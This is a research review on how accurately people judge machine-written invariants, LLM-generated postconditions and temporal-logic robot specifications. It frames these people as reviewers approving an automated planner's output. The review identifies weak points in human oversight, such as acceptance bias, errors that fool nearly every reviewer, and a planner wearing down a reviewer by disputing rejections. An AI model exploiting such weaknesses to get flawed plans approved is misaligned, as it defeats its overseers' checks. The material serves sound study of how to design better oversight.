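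The experiment gave students a simpler task, which was to choose among three possible repairs to a specification that wrongly kept a cat out of a club. Of the 28 students who saw a core, 79 percent chose the right repair, compared with 66 percent of the 35 who saw provenance, a narrower kind of output that highlights only the conditions responsible for a fact in one example. The researchers suspect that the extra condition in the core made students think about the whole specification, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

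Workers on Mechanical Turk showed the opposite pattern. They read English versions of two simpler specifications and had to identify the condition that ruled out a certain situation. Among those who had passed a training exercise, 54 percent answered correctly with provenance and 18 percent with cores for one specification, and 73 and 43 percent for the other. Both differences were statistically significant. For the first specification, provenance highlighted only one condition, and 46 percent of the workers who saw it still chose a different one.

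Neither experiment included a group without highlighting, so they can't show whether highlighting cores or provenance is better than none. The results suggest that the best form of feedback depends on the reader and the task, so a tool's designers can't assume that what helps specialists will help a reviewer who reads an English translation.

The evidence is better for tools that let people follow a program's execution. Danas and colleagues cite an experiment by Hentschel, Hähnle and Bubel that compared two interfaces for a program verifier. Less experienced users did significantly better with the one that works like a debugger. Runge and colleagues cite related work by Hentschel and others on code review, in which a debugger that runs a program on symbols instead of particular values helped people find errors in existing programs. Finding errors is closer to a reviewer's task than writing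 a proof is, but these reviewers were looking for errors in code, not in invariants.

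## How well programmers judge invariants and assertions produced by machines

Two experiments asked people to review machine-produced statements and judge whether they were true. Both report accuracy separately for true and false statements, so they can reveal a bias toward accepting statements, which the studies of students and tool users could not.

### Thirty students without a checker

In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) studied 11 graduate students at KAIST and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University, both in South Korea. Each student received a printout of one Java class implementing a stack, a matrix or a polynomial. Students first spent 20 or 25 minutes writing five invariants for the class to get to know the code. They then received the same code with 84 to 127 conditions inferred by Daikon, and marked each condition correct or incorrect,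 or left it undecided.

These conditions were postconditions and class invariants. The researchers left out preconditions because a precondition depends on how a routine is meant to be used, which a reader can't learn from the code. They also told students to assume the program was correct, so students only had to judge whether each condition matched what the code does.

Daikon inferred its conditions from only 1,000 random tests of each class, and between 17 and 35 percent of them were false. To find the false ones, the researchers ran 100,000 random tests and then a second test program for 24 hours, and three of them searched by hand for counterexamples to the remaining conditions. They had no working tool that could prove those conditions, so a few of the "correct" invariants may be false.

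| Class and university | True invariants judged correctly | False invariants judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stack, KAIST | 90.9% | 55.5% |
| Matrix, KAIST | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| Polynomial, KAIST | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Stack, Kyungpook | 74.5% | 41.4% |
| Matrix, Kyungpook | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| Polynomial, Kyungpook | 68.3% | 54.7% |

On average, students failed on 9.1 to 31.7 percent of the true invariants and on 26.1 to 58.6 percent of the false ones. (The paper's introduction in one place gives 39.8 percent instead of 31.7, but its results give 31.7.) The difference in failure rates between true and false invariants was statistically significant at both universities.

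The table seems to count an undecided answer as a failure, since individual students' scores are exact fractions of the full list, such as 22 of 70. Students who left a false invariant undecided did not approve it, so students probably approved false invariants less often than the table suggests. The difference is probably small, because most students left few invariants undecided.

Staats and colleagues had expected the students to have trouble with false invariants. They were surprised by how many true ones the students rejected, because they had assumed that people would rarely imagine a counterexample that doesn't exist. They consider rejecting a true invariant the less serious mistake, because a cautious person who tries to demonstrate the violation will discover that there isn't one, while accepting a false invariant may cause confusion much later.

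The students also had little time. At Kyungpook they had 35 minutes for at least 84 invariants, or about 25 seconds each, and at KAIST they had between 28 and 42 seconds each. Anyone reviewing a dangerous plan would presumably take longer.

According to Staats and colleagues, an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst concluded that people usually find it easy to remove Daikon's false invariants. The 33 participants in that study used ESC/Java, a static checker, which looks for errors in code without running it. They had problems only with invariants that the checker handled poorly. The two results are compatible, because people reading a printout have to find violations without the warnings that a checker forces them to address. The earlier study also did not measure what share of the invariants people judged correctly.

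### Why some invariants fooled nearly everyone

Staats and colleagues tested whether success could be predicted from students' grades, years of programming and confidence, or from the number of operators and variables in each invariant. No correlation exceeded 0.3, and none was consistent across the classes. Combining the measures did not improve the predictions. The size and complexity of a class's code also made no clear difference, but with three to seven students per class, the study could have detected only a large effect.

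In most of the groups, the majority of invariants were each misjudged by 20 to 80 percent of students. The researchers had expected most invariants to be obvious and almost everyone to misjudge the rest. Students who got the hard invariants right also tended to do well overall, so the differences in difficulty were not just due to chance.

A few false invariants fooled more than 80 percent of the students. One concerned the routine that returns the top item of a stack, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the routine returns null exactly when the stack is empty. But a program can also push null onto the stack, and when null is the top item, the routine returns null although the stack is not empty.

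Another concerned a routine that builds a matrix from an array A by storing A itself. Daikon inferred that the stored array and A have equal elements. This is false when A is null, because the comparison function Daikon uses treats null as unequal to everything, including null. The students were given that function's code, but they had to notice that it mattered to a claim that seemed too obvious to need checking.

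Both invariants roughly match what the programmer probably intended, and each fails only in a case that hardly anyone would think of. Staats and colleagues conclude that people misjudge these invariants because of their preconceptions about how a program or a notation ought to behave. A reviewer who shares the planner's assumptions about normal operation would be prone to the same mistake.

### Postconditions written by language models

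*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten postconditions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for short functions. The survey used 26 functions, each with one true and one false postcondition. A postcondition counted as false if at least one correct output for a valid input would violate it. As in the Korean experiments, participants assumed that the function was correct.

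The programmers correctly judged 73.9 percent of the true postconditions but only 49.0 percent of the false ones, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. They spent an average of more than two minutes on each question, so they were not rushed, and the time limit can't fully explain the students' results.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. It was no lower when the postcondition was false or when their answer was wrong. The researchers found no evidence that experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. They suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that finding a violation may be harder than confirming a true statement.

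The false postcondition that deceived the most people in the examples they describe belongs to a function called `common`. It takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without repeats. With the variables renamed, the postcondition is:

```
result == sorted([x for x in first
                  if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The right-hand side goes through the first list and keeps each x that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. Suppose the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4. The correct result is a single 1. Both copies of 1 in the first list pass the test, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the result. The right-hand side is therefore 1, 1, which differs from the result, so the postcondition rejects a correct answer.

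Only 10 percent of the people who saw this postcondition rejected it. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts copies in the result and does not account for copies in the first list, though it looks as if it removes repeats. The postcondition holds for both examples in the function's documentation. One example contains a repeated number, but the repeat is in the second list, where it does not make the postcondition fail. A reader who tried the postcondition on these examples would therefore have become more confident in it.

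By contrast, 92.3 percent approved the true postcondition for the same function. It requires the result to be in order, without repeats, and to contain only elements that are in both lists. But an empty result always satisfies it, which is the same gap that experts missed in the specification Lahiri describes.

People did nearly as badly with a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. Only 17.6 percent rejected its false postcondition. A false postcondition the paper discusses for this function compares pairs of numbers but skips every pair with equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of an element with itself. For the list 2, 2, the function correctly returns true, but the postcondition evaluates to false.

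The pattern was reversed for a function about matching parentheses. Most people rejected whichever postcondition they saw, so 82.4 percent were right about the false one and 18.2 percent about the true one. The tendency to accept is therefore an average over many statements and doesn't hold for every one. On average, about 14 people judged each postcondition, so the percentages for any one function are rough.

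### How people reached their verdicts

Participants who wrongly accepted a false postcondition took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123. With true postconditions, right and wrong answers took about equally long. This does not prove that slower reading prevents mistakes, because someone who notices a problem may then need extra time to confirm it.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while each judged three false and two true postconditions. Many compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause. This works well when the error is an omission, and one participant quickly saw that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". But it works badly for `common`, whose false postcondition seems to cover every clause of the description. It mentions both lists, sorts the elements and appears to exclude repeats.

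Others followed the data through the formula, tried examples or relied on intuition. Participants used examples that violate the postcondition in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged it false. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. People therefore seldom searched for a violation in a statement that looked fine to them, although only such a search would have exposed the worst errors.

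Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those 12 were wrong. Only four of the other 38 were wrong. Overall, the participants did much better than those in the survey. Even if all 11 mistakes concerned false postconditions, they would still have caught 19 of 30, or 63 percent. People may be more careful when they explain their reasoning to a researcher, though a study of ten volunteers without a comparison group can't establish that. If they are, asking for explanations would be an easy way to improve any review.

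The form of a statement may also matter. In exploratory tests on the survey data, people were more often right about postconditions that check a type or an arithmetic equality, and less often about if-then statements and statements about the elements of a collection. The last two differences were borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.07), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If the differences are real, many invariants may be harder to judge correctly, because they often cover every element of a collection or apply whenever some condition is met.

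### English comments beside the formula

Kaufman and colleagues originally designed their survey to find out whether explanations help. Each participant judged some postconditions with no comment and others with a comment in English. The comment meant the same as the postcondition, required more, required less, or required more in some ways and less in others. For the true postcondition of `common`, the comment that required less said that the result is sorted and contains elements of both lists, but left out that it has no repeats.

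The researchers preregistered a prediction that comments would improve accuracy. Comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they were exact. People spent about 20 seconds longer on a postcondition with an exact comment than on one without a comment.

Comments that left something out lowered the odds of a correct judgment by 42 percent compared with exact comments (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3 percent with incomplete comments and 62.7 percent with none, although the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. Confidence was higher with incomplete comments (4.25) than with none (3.99). An incomplete explanation may therefore leave a reviewer less accurate but more confident than no explanation.

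These participants could all read Python, so they did not have to rely on the English version to find out what the postcondition meant. The experiment does not show how well reviewers would do if they could read only the English. But participants did not reliably notice when a comment and a formula disagreed, which suggests that the English version needs its own check, like the one in Amster and colleagues' tool.

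Comments can still help people understand a program if a machine has verified them. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, showed C programs to Mechanical Turk workers who said they worked in information technology. For each of ten multiple-choice questions, at least 20 workers saw the program with comments that a model checker had verified, and at least 20 others saw it without them. The comments raised accuracy on eight of the questions. On one, about the order in which a program prints some numbers, accuracy rose from 40 to 100 percent.

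Each question asked about a fact that one of the comments stated, so some workers probably just read the answer. Nobody had to decide whether a comment was true, which is the skill that Kaufman and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues instead measured how much people gain from true statements they can trust.

Even the verified comments can be false for the full program, because the model checker examined only a reduced version in which no loop ran more than five times. The comments give this limit in a short tag that a reader could easily overlook, and Wu and colleagues warn that partial guarantees may lead people to believe the whole program is correct.

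*SpecSyn* (2026) reports another user study, which asked only for opinions. Its 17 participants rated 70 pairs of code and specifications on how well the specification explained the program and captured its purpose. They agreed unusually closely that one tool's specifications were accurate. Agreement in such ratings is weak evidence that the specifications are right, because Kaufman's participants were just as confident when they were wrong.

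### True but too weak

Besides judging whether each postcondition was true, Kaufman's participants rated how completely it described the function's behaviour. For true postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of deliberately altered programs that the postcondition would catch. The researchers take this as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness. With hundreds of ratings the correlation is statistically significant, but it is weak, so a person's rating is a poor predictor of how many errors a postcondition can detect.

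Participants also rated true postconditions as somewhat more complete than false ones, with averages of 2.66 and 2.35. Perhaps they sensed that something was wrong with the false ones but couldn't identify it.

*An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) tested strength more directly by asking 39 people whether an assertion was wrong, too weak or neither. An assertion counted as wrong if it fails when the program behaves correctly, and too weak if it passes when the program misbehaves. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from choosing among the three answers at random.

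One of their examples is a routine that sets max to the larger of a and b. The assertion checks that max is at least as large as both. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes max = −a instead of max = a. With a = −1 and b = −110, max becomes 1 instead of −1. The assertion still passes because 1 is greater than both numbers. To catch the error, it must also check that max equals a or b.

The researchers' software finds such cases by inserting faults into the program and looking for ones that the assertion does not detect. It also searches for correct runs on which an assertion fails. For example, if a routine computes x − y and asserts that the result differs from x, the software finds that the assertion fails when y = 0.

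In a second experiment, 29 other people tried to repair faulty assertions after learning what type of fault each one had. Those with the software made 33 percent of the assertions fully correct and 67 percent at least partly correct, compared with 21 and 43 percent for those without it.

### What an approval is worth

These error rates make it possible to calculate how much an approval should change someone's confidence in a statement. Kaufman's participants approved 73.9 percent of true postconditions and 51.0 percent of false ones. If a share p of all the statements is true before the review, the share of the approved statements that is true is

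0.739p / (0.739p + 0.510(1 − p)).

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 statements, 900 of them true. The reviewer approves 665 of the true ones and 51 of the 100 false ones. Of the 716 approved statements, 93 percent are true, compared with 90 percent before the review.

| True before the review | True among those approved | True among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 90% | 93% | 83% |
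| 99% | 99.3% | 98.1% |

When 90 percent of the statements are true, more than four out of five rejections are mistakes (last column). A planner who is usually right would therefore have good reason to dispute each rejection, and a reviewer who kept losing these disputes might stop objecting.

The students' results are similar. Depending on the class and the university, a student's approval would raise a 50 percent chance to between 56 and 74 percent, and a 90 percent chance to between 92 and 96 percent. These figures are slightly too low if the students' undecided answers count as failures.

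The calculation assumes that people would approve the same share of false statements when false statements are rare, though half of the postconditions in the survey were false. It also assumes that the errors are no harder to see than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to carry over to newer models because they studied people. But a better model would presumably make fewer obvious errors, and the rest might be more like the false postcondition of `common`, which people approved 90 percent of the time. They approved its true counterpart 92.3 percent of the time. If every error were of this kind, an approval would raise the chance that a postcondition is true from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

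### Adding more reviewers

One remedy is to require several reviewers to approve each statement. If each reviewer independently approves 51 percent of false statements, three reviewers will all approve a false statement 13 percent of the time.

People don't make mistakes independently, however, because some false statements fool almost everyone. Suppose that half of the false statements fool 90 percent of reviewers, as with `common`, and the other half fool 12 percent. The average is still 51 percent, but unanimous approval now provides much less protection:

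| Reviewers who must all approve | False statements approved, all equally hard | False statements approved, half of them very hard | True statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 74% |
| 3 | 13% | 37% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 5% |

In the table's third column, ten reviewers still let through 17 percent of the false statements, nearly all of them from the hard half. They also block 95 percent of the true statements, because the table assumes that each true statement is equally likely to be rejected by mistake. A majority vote would be worse at catching hard errors. With three people like those in the survey, at most one would object to the false postcondition for `common` 97 percent of the time, so the group would approve it.

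The Korean experiments give more encouraging evidence that people make different mistakes. In each group of students, there were at most six invariants that nobody got right. At least one student therefore usually had the right answer, but it is hard to know which student to believe.

One solution is to require evidence with each objection. In *AuXSpec*, reviewers could record an error in a specification only if they supplied a specific case that exposed it. A mistaken objection then can't block a true statement, because no valid case exists to support it. The rule also lets a single person with a counterexample overrule any number of approvals.

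The rule helps only if someone finds a counterexample. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of noticing an error, it takes 29 independent reviewers to have a 95 percent chance that at least one notices it. Searching by machine would probably take less work. A tool that tried short lists at random would soon produce one like 1, 1, 2 and expose the error in `common`.

Two reviewers in the same project each examined 60 specifications written by the project's own models, and 20 of these were given to both. They agreed on all 20, including two that had errors. This shows that their objections were reliable, as expected, since each objection came with a failing case. They could still have missed errors that both of them overlooked.

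An error that passed the project's earlier review shows how this can happen. The specification contained a formula of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where the arrow means "implies" and the double arrow "exactly when". Its writer meant that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean instead parsed it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", for every i. When i is n or more, "i < n → A" is automatically true, so B would have to be true as well, and the specification therefore rejected every possible output. Anyone who read the formula in the natural way would have approved it, so adding more such readers would not have helped.

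Pooling reviewers' answers also can't supply information that all the reviewers lack. Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013), in *CrowdOracles*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge assertions that a tool had generated for Java tests. They assigned up to 50 workers to each task and studied ways of combining the answers. The crowd could do well, but its performance depended strongly on whether the workers had passed a qualification test and on how clear the documentation was. In one of the harder cases, the documentation said that a routine returned null when no value was stored, but the routine returns a number and so can't return null. Additional workers, however careful, would still have had to judge the assertion against this incorrect description.

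### When the program may be wrong

Pastore and colleagues asked people to compare an assertion with what the program should do. Their tool generated assertions from programs that contained faults, so a fault could produce an assertion that matched the program's behaviour but contradicted its documentation. One such assertion was that a newly created stack is not empty. The students in Korea and the programmers in Kaufman's survey had an easier standard to apply, because they could treat the program as correct.

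A person who reviews a plan can't do that, because the plan itself may be wrong. The two main experiments tested whether people can recognise a true statement about a given program. They did not test whether people can recognise the right property, because participants never had to consider that the program might do something its users did not want. Kaufman's participants saw a description of each function's purpose, but the function always met it.

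The experiments did not test inductiveness either. In the multiplication program from the first chapter, res <= n\*m would have counted as a correct invariant although it can't be proved by induction on its own. Postconditions don't need to be inductive, since they only have to hold when a routine finishes. Daikon's class invariants could have been used to test inductiveness, but the students only had to say whether each was true.

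Reviews of formal specifications come closer to judging the right property. The reviewers in *AuXSpec* compared specifications with descriptions of programming problems. Of the 100 machine-written specifications that had already passed automatic tests and checks by language models, they found 90 correct. The other ten had errors only in the precondition, which defines the allowed inputs. Three, for example, left out a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Random tests had missed the errors because they rarely produced an input near the missing limit.

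These reviewers had more expertise than the survey's participants, and they could supply a failing case for every error they reported. But there was no independent list of errors to compare with theirs, so nobody knows how many they missed.

Specifications written by experts and used as references can also contain errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with expert-written specifications in Lean, and classified 80 of the reference specifications as flawed. An AI model, Claude, made the diagnoses, so some may be wrong. In 48 cases the fault was in how the specification was expressed in Lean, including 12 with symbols grouped in an unintended way. Another 15 used "and" instead of "implies". For example, to say that every item below position n is positive, one writes that, for every i, i < n implies that item i is positive. With "and", the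 formula would mean that every i is below n, which is false.

In 21 of the other cases, the specification was based on a misreading of the problem's description. Specifications that Claude itself wrote had almost no notation errors. Most of their errors were missing constraints, like those in *AuXSpec*. Reviewers who have learned from human-written specifications to look for misplaced symbols may therefore look for the wrong kind of error in machine-written ones.

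## How well people judge whether a formal specification makes a robot's plan safe

A specification for a robot usually allows many plans, and whoever approves the specification approves all of them. The students and programmers who reviewed machine-written statements only had to decide whether each one was true of a given program. Someone who reviews a robot's specification has to decide whether it is sufficient, meaning that every plan it allows achieves what people want. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have tested this skill in two experiments, with discouraging results.

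### "Always", "eventually" and time bounds

Engineers often write such specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of states and has four main operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds now and in every later state ("always") |
| F(x) | x holds now or in some later state ("eventually") |
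| X(x) | x holds in the next state |
| x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that ("until") |

If G(x) is true of every run of a process, then x is an invariant. The other operators can express properties that an invariant can't, such as the requirement that the robot will arrive.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time bounds, and it can compare measured quantities such as speed or position with fixed numbers. Suppose a robot wins a game on a grid if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent that stands still. Someone proposes this specification:

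```
F[0,30](robot is at the goal)
and G[0,20](robot is more than one square from the opponent)
```

The specification requires the robot to be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30, and to keep its distance from the opponent at every step from 0 to 20. A robot that goes straight to the goal in eight steps, well clear of the opponent, satisfies the specification and wins. A robot that wanders for 20 steps, passes right beside the opponent at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 28 also satisfies it, but loses. The specification is therefore unsafe, and extending the distance requirement to step 30 repairs it.

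A specification can also fail because no plan can satisfy it, as when it requires the robot to reach a goal eight steps away within three steps. It is then true that every plan the specification allows wins, but only because it allows none. Similarly, cnt < m implied the multiplication program's guarantee only because it contradicted the exit condition.

### Missing the plans that lose

Many robotics researchers recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can interpret it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none reported an experiment in which people other than the paper's authors tried to interpret the specifications.

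Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The participants learned the notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game, in which blue robots must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots that never move. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases chosen at random from 60, each consisting of a starting map and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants could answer that the specification was valid (every plan satisfying it wins), that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lose.

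On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, more than the average participant.

Participants were right about valid specifications significantly more often than they were wrong, but they were wrong significantly more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and by an even larger margin. Programmers who judged machine-written postconditions showed the same asymmetry. Siu and colleagues conclude that their participants were biased towards approving specifications, although some of the wrong answers about losing specifications may have been "no plan can satisfy it", which would still have kept the robot from running.

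People more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely among people with the same level of familiarity. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and they were no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help identify which of their judgments were correct.

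The experts also chose each of the three answers about as often as everyone else, so they showed no sign of being less inclined to approve. But with only 13 experts, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Formulas, English text and decision trees

Siu and colleagues tested whether the symbols were causing the low scores by presenting specifications in three formats. Some were raw formulas. Others were English text, with each condition on its own line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. The rest were decision trees, which many machine learning researchers regard as easy to interpret.

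The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Several commented that it was closer to natural language. Some people found the trees the easiest format, while others found them the hardest.

This fits the finding that English comments did not help programmers judge postconditions. In both experiments, people received an accurate English version but still had to work out its consequences. The sentence "at every step from 0 to 20, the robot is more than one square from the opponent" is clear, but readers still have to notice that it doesn't cover step 25.

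Longer and more deeply nested specifications did not produce significantly more errors either, although there was a slight trend that way. All the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues point out that all but the simplest robots would need much longer ones, so the experiment can't show that length has no effect on errors.

### Making people draw example plans

People may approve unsafe specifications because they do not explore what the specifications allow, so making them explore might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same laboratory, tried this with 55 people and a simpler game. The blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player, as in the example above. Each participant judged ten specifications, answering either that the robot always wins or that it could lose.

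Participants in two of the three groups had to support their answers by drawing trajectories, which are step-by-step paths across the grid. Those who answered that the robot always wins had to draw three trajectories that satisfied the specification and in which the robot won. Those who answered that it could lose had to draw one that satisfied the specification and in which it lost. Software rejected trajectories that broke the specification for one of these groups, but nobody checked the other group's trajectories. The third group, a control, answered without drawing anything.

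| Group | Participants analysed | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trajectories | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent. All three groups did better than chance but did not differ significantly from each other, even though drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 15 percentage points or more. A gain of five points is therefore possible, but it would not make these participants dependable reviewers.

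Drawing trajectories may not have helped because a specification is unsafe if even one trajectory that satisfies it loses. Drawing three that win doesn't prove that the specification is safe, since a fourth might lose. A person who looks only for winning trajectories will find them in almost any unsafe specification, and can then draw everything the experiment asked for without looking for one that loses.

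In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the trajectories violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time bound by one step, while others ignored entire conditions. People who correctly judged a specification safe were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it, but for unsafe specifications, people who judged incorrectly were more likely to have done so. They had evidently understood the specification well enough to find plans that satisfied it, but had not found one that lost. Some of the people who correctly rejected an unsafe specification had drawn a losing plan that the specification forbade, so a planner could have shown that their objection was mistaken.

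Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between safe and unsafe specifications, so acceptance bias may depend on how the question is asked. Two groups had to draw three trajectories to approve a specification but only one to reject it, which could have offset a tendency to approve, though this can't explain the control group's answers. The study also collected less than a quarter as many answers as the earlier study, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

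### Why 45 and 65 percent are not comparable

The 20-point difference between the two averages doesn't show that people got 20 points better, mainly because the experiments offered different numbers of answers. A person who guesses at random scores 33 percent with three answers and 50 percent with two. One common correction, which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1, gives (0.45 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.18, for the experiment with three answers and (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.30, for the one with two. This shrinks the gap but doesn't make the comparison fair, because the correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, and Siu's participants did not.

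The three-answer experiment also counted an answer as wrong if a participant rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason. Merging the two kinds of rejection would raise the 45 percent by an unknown amount.

Other differences between the studies could have raised or lowered the scores. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people whose behavior showed they had given up, such as spending less than a minute on each question, which probably raised the average. Their specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, but their game was simpler because the robot did not have to bring anything home. The safest comparison is between each result and what the task requires. Neither 45 nor 65 percent would be acceptable for someone whose approval is supposed to keep a robot from causing an accident.

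### Misreading temporal formulas

Some wrong judgments probably start with a misreading of the specification. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying such misreadings after two of them attended a roboticist's talk (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022). The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed it.

They surveyed students in three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues added later surveys of students from courses on self-programming agents and embedded systems, and of 24 people from a research symposium on temporal logic and their colleagues. The first three rows of the table come from the original surveys and the rest from the later ones.

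| Respondents | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Students of self-programming agents, two years | 16% in both years | 21% and 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 20% | 34% |
| 24 students of embedded systems | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in every group, people made more mistakes writing formulas than describing them. That is encouraging for reviewers, who mostly read formulas, though even specialists misdescribed between 15 and 20 percent of short formulas about three coloured lights.

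The symposium respondents did no better than the students of self-programming agents. The students had recently attended lectures on temporal logic and done an earlier set of exercises, while many of the researchers answered in 15 minutes during a meeting. Recent practice may matter as much as a reputation for expertise.

People often read an "always" into a formula that doesn't contain one. The formula Red ⇒ X(X(X(Red))) requires only that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three states later. Several students and researchers took it to apply whenever the light is on. Without a G ("always") in front, the robot specification "if a person is near, the robot stops in the next state" would likewise apply only at the start, so it wouldn't protect someone who walks up later.

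Readers also mistake conditional requirements for unconditional ones. One formula required every state with the red light on to be followed by a state with it off and then by another with it on. Some respondents described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that respondents might have noticed their mistake if the survey had also asked them for a run that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

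"Until" causes misunderstandings because English uses the word in more than one way. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most readers would expect the second robot's motor to stop on arrival. The formula "motor on U at destination" doesn't require this, so a robot that keeps its motor running after it arrives still satisfies it.

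Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the same mistake with "eventually". Asked to express that the red light is on in exactly one state, they wrote that eventually red is on and is off in every state after that. The sequence on, off, on, off, off, … satisfies this formula even though the light is on twice, because it stays off after the third state. People who make this mistake seem to assume that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens.

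All of these errors make the reader think a specification forbids more than it does. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency among about 254 users of an online LTL tutor, who answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent wrong. The two most common kinds of mistake were expecting an "always" that was not there and otherwise expecting a formula to be stronger than it was. Readers who overestimate what specifications forbid will approve unsafe ones, even without a general tendency to say yes.

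An important exception is that many students underestimated what "x until y" requires. The formula is true only if y eventually happens, but half of the logic students in one year, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud in another, believed it could be true even if y never happens.

A formula's meaning can depend on whether the plan ends. In a run that goes on forever, G(F(robot checks the door)) means the robot will check the door again and again. In a finite plan, the same formula requires only that the robot is checking the door in the last state, because that one check is still to come in every earlier state. When the later surveys asked whether certain equations between formulas hold for finite runs, the students of self-programming agents were wrong 7 percent of the time and the symposium respondents 21 percent.

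### Readers trained in the Z notation

Temporal logic may be unusually tricky, so studies of other notations are also relevant. One such notation, Z, describes a system's data and operations using sets and ordinary logic. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) tested whether people reason better when the logic is explicit. They found that people draw many of the same faulty inferences from formal specifications as from everyday language.

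Siu and colleagues, summarising this research, report that even computer scientists trained in Z showed a matching bias, judging a case relevant because it mentioned the same things as the rule. For example, the rule "if the door is open, the motor is off" is broken only when the door is open and the motor is on, so a reviewer should check the times when the motor is on. A reviewer with a matching bias checks the times when the motor is off, because the rule mentions them. Vinter's participants also relied on real-world knowledge when a specification referred to familiar objects. Years of experience with formal methods best predicted accuracy. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

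Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) are more optimistic in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. They gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students in Klagenfurt, Austria, who had about two months' training in Z and no time limit. The students correctly answered 89 percent of the questions about mathematical symbols, 79 percent about implications, and 63 percent about operations that a specification describes incompletely. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the earlier findings do not necessarily hold.

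Siu and colleagues object that all of these students were taking a course on specification, and that they did best on questions that mostly required them to recognise symbols. The students still did far better than chance, so poor performance is not inevitable. But they did worst on the kinds of question that a safety reviewer would face most often. They handled a single implication correctly 83 percent of the time, but only 66 percent when one implication was nested inside another, as in the rule "if the alarm sounds, then if the door is open, the robot stops".

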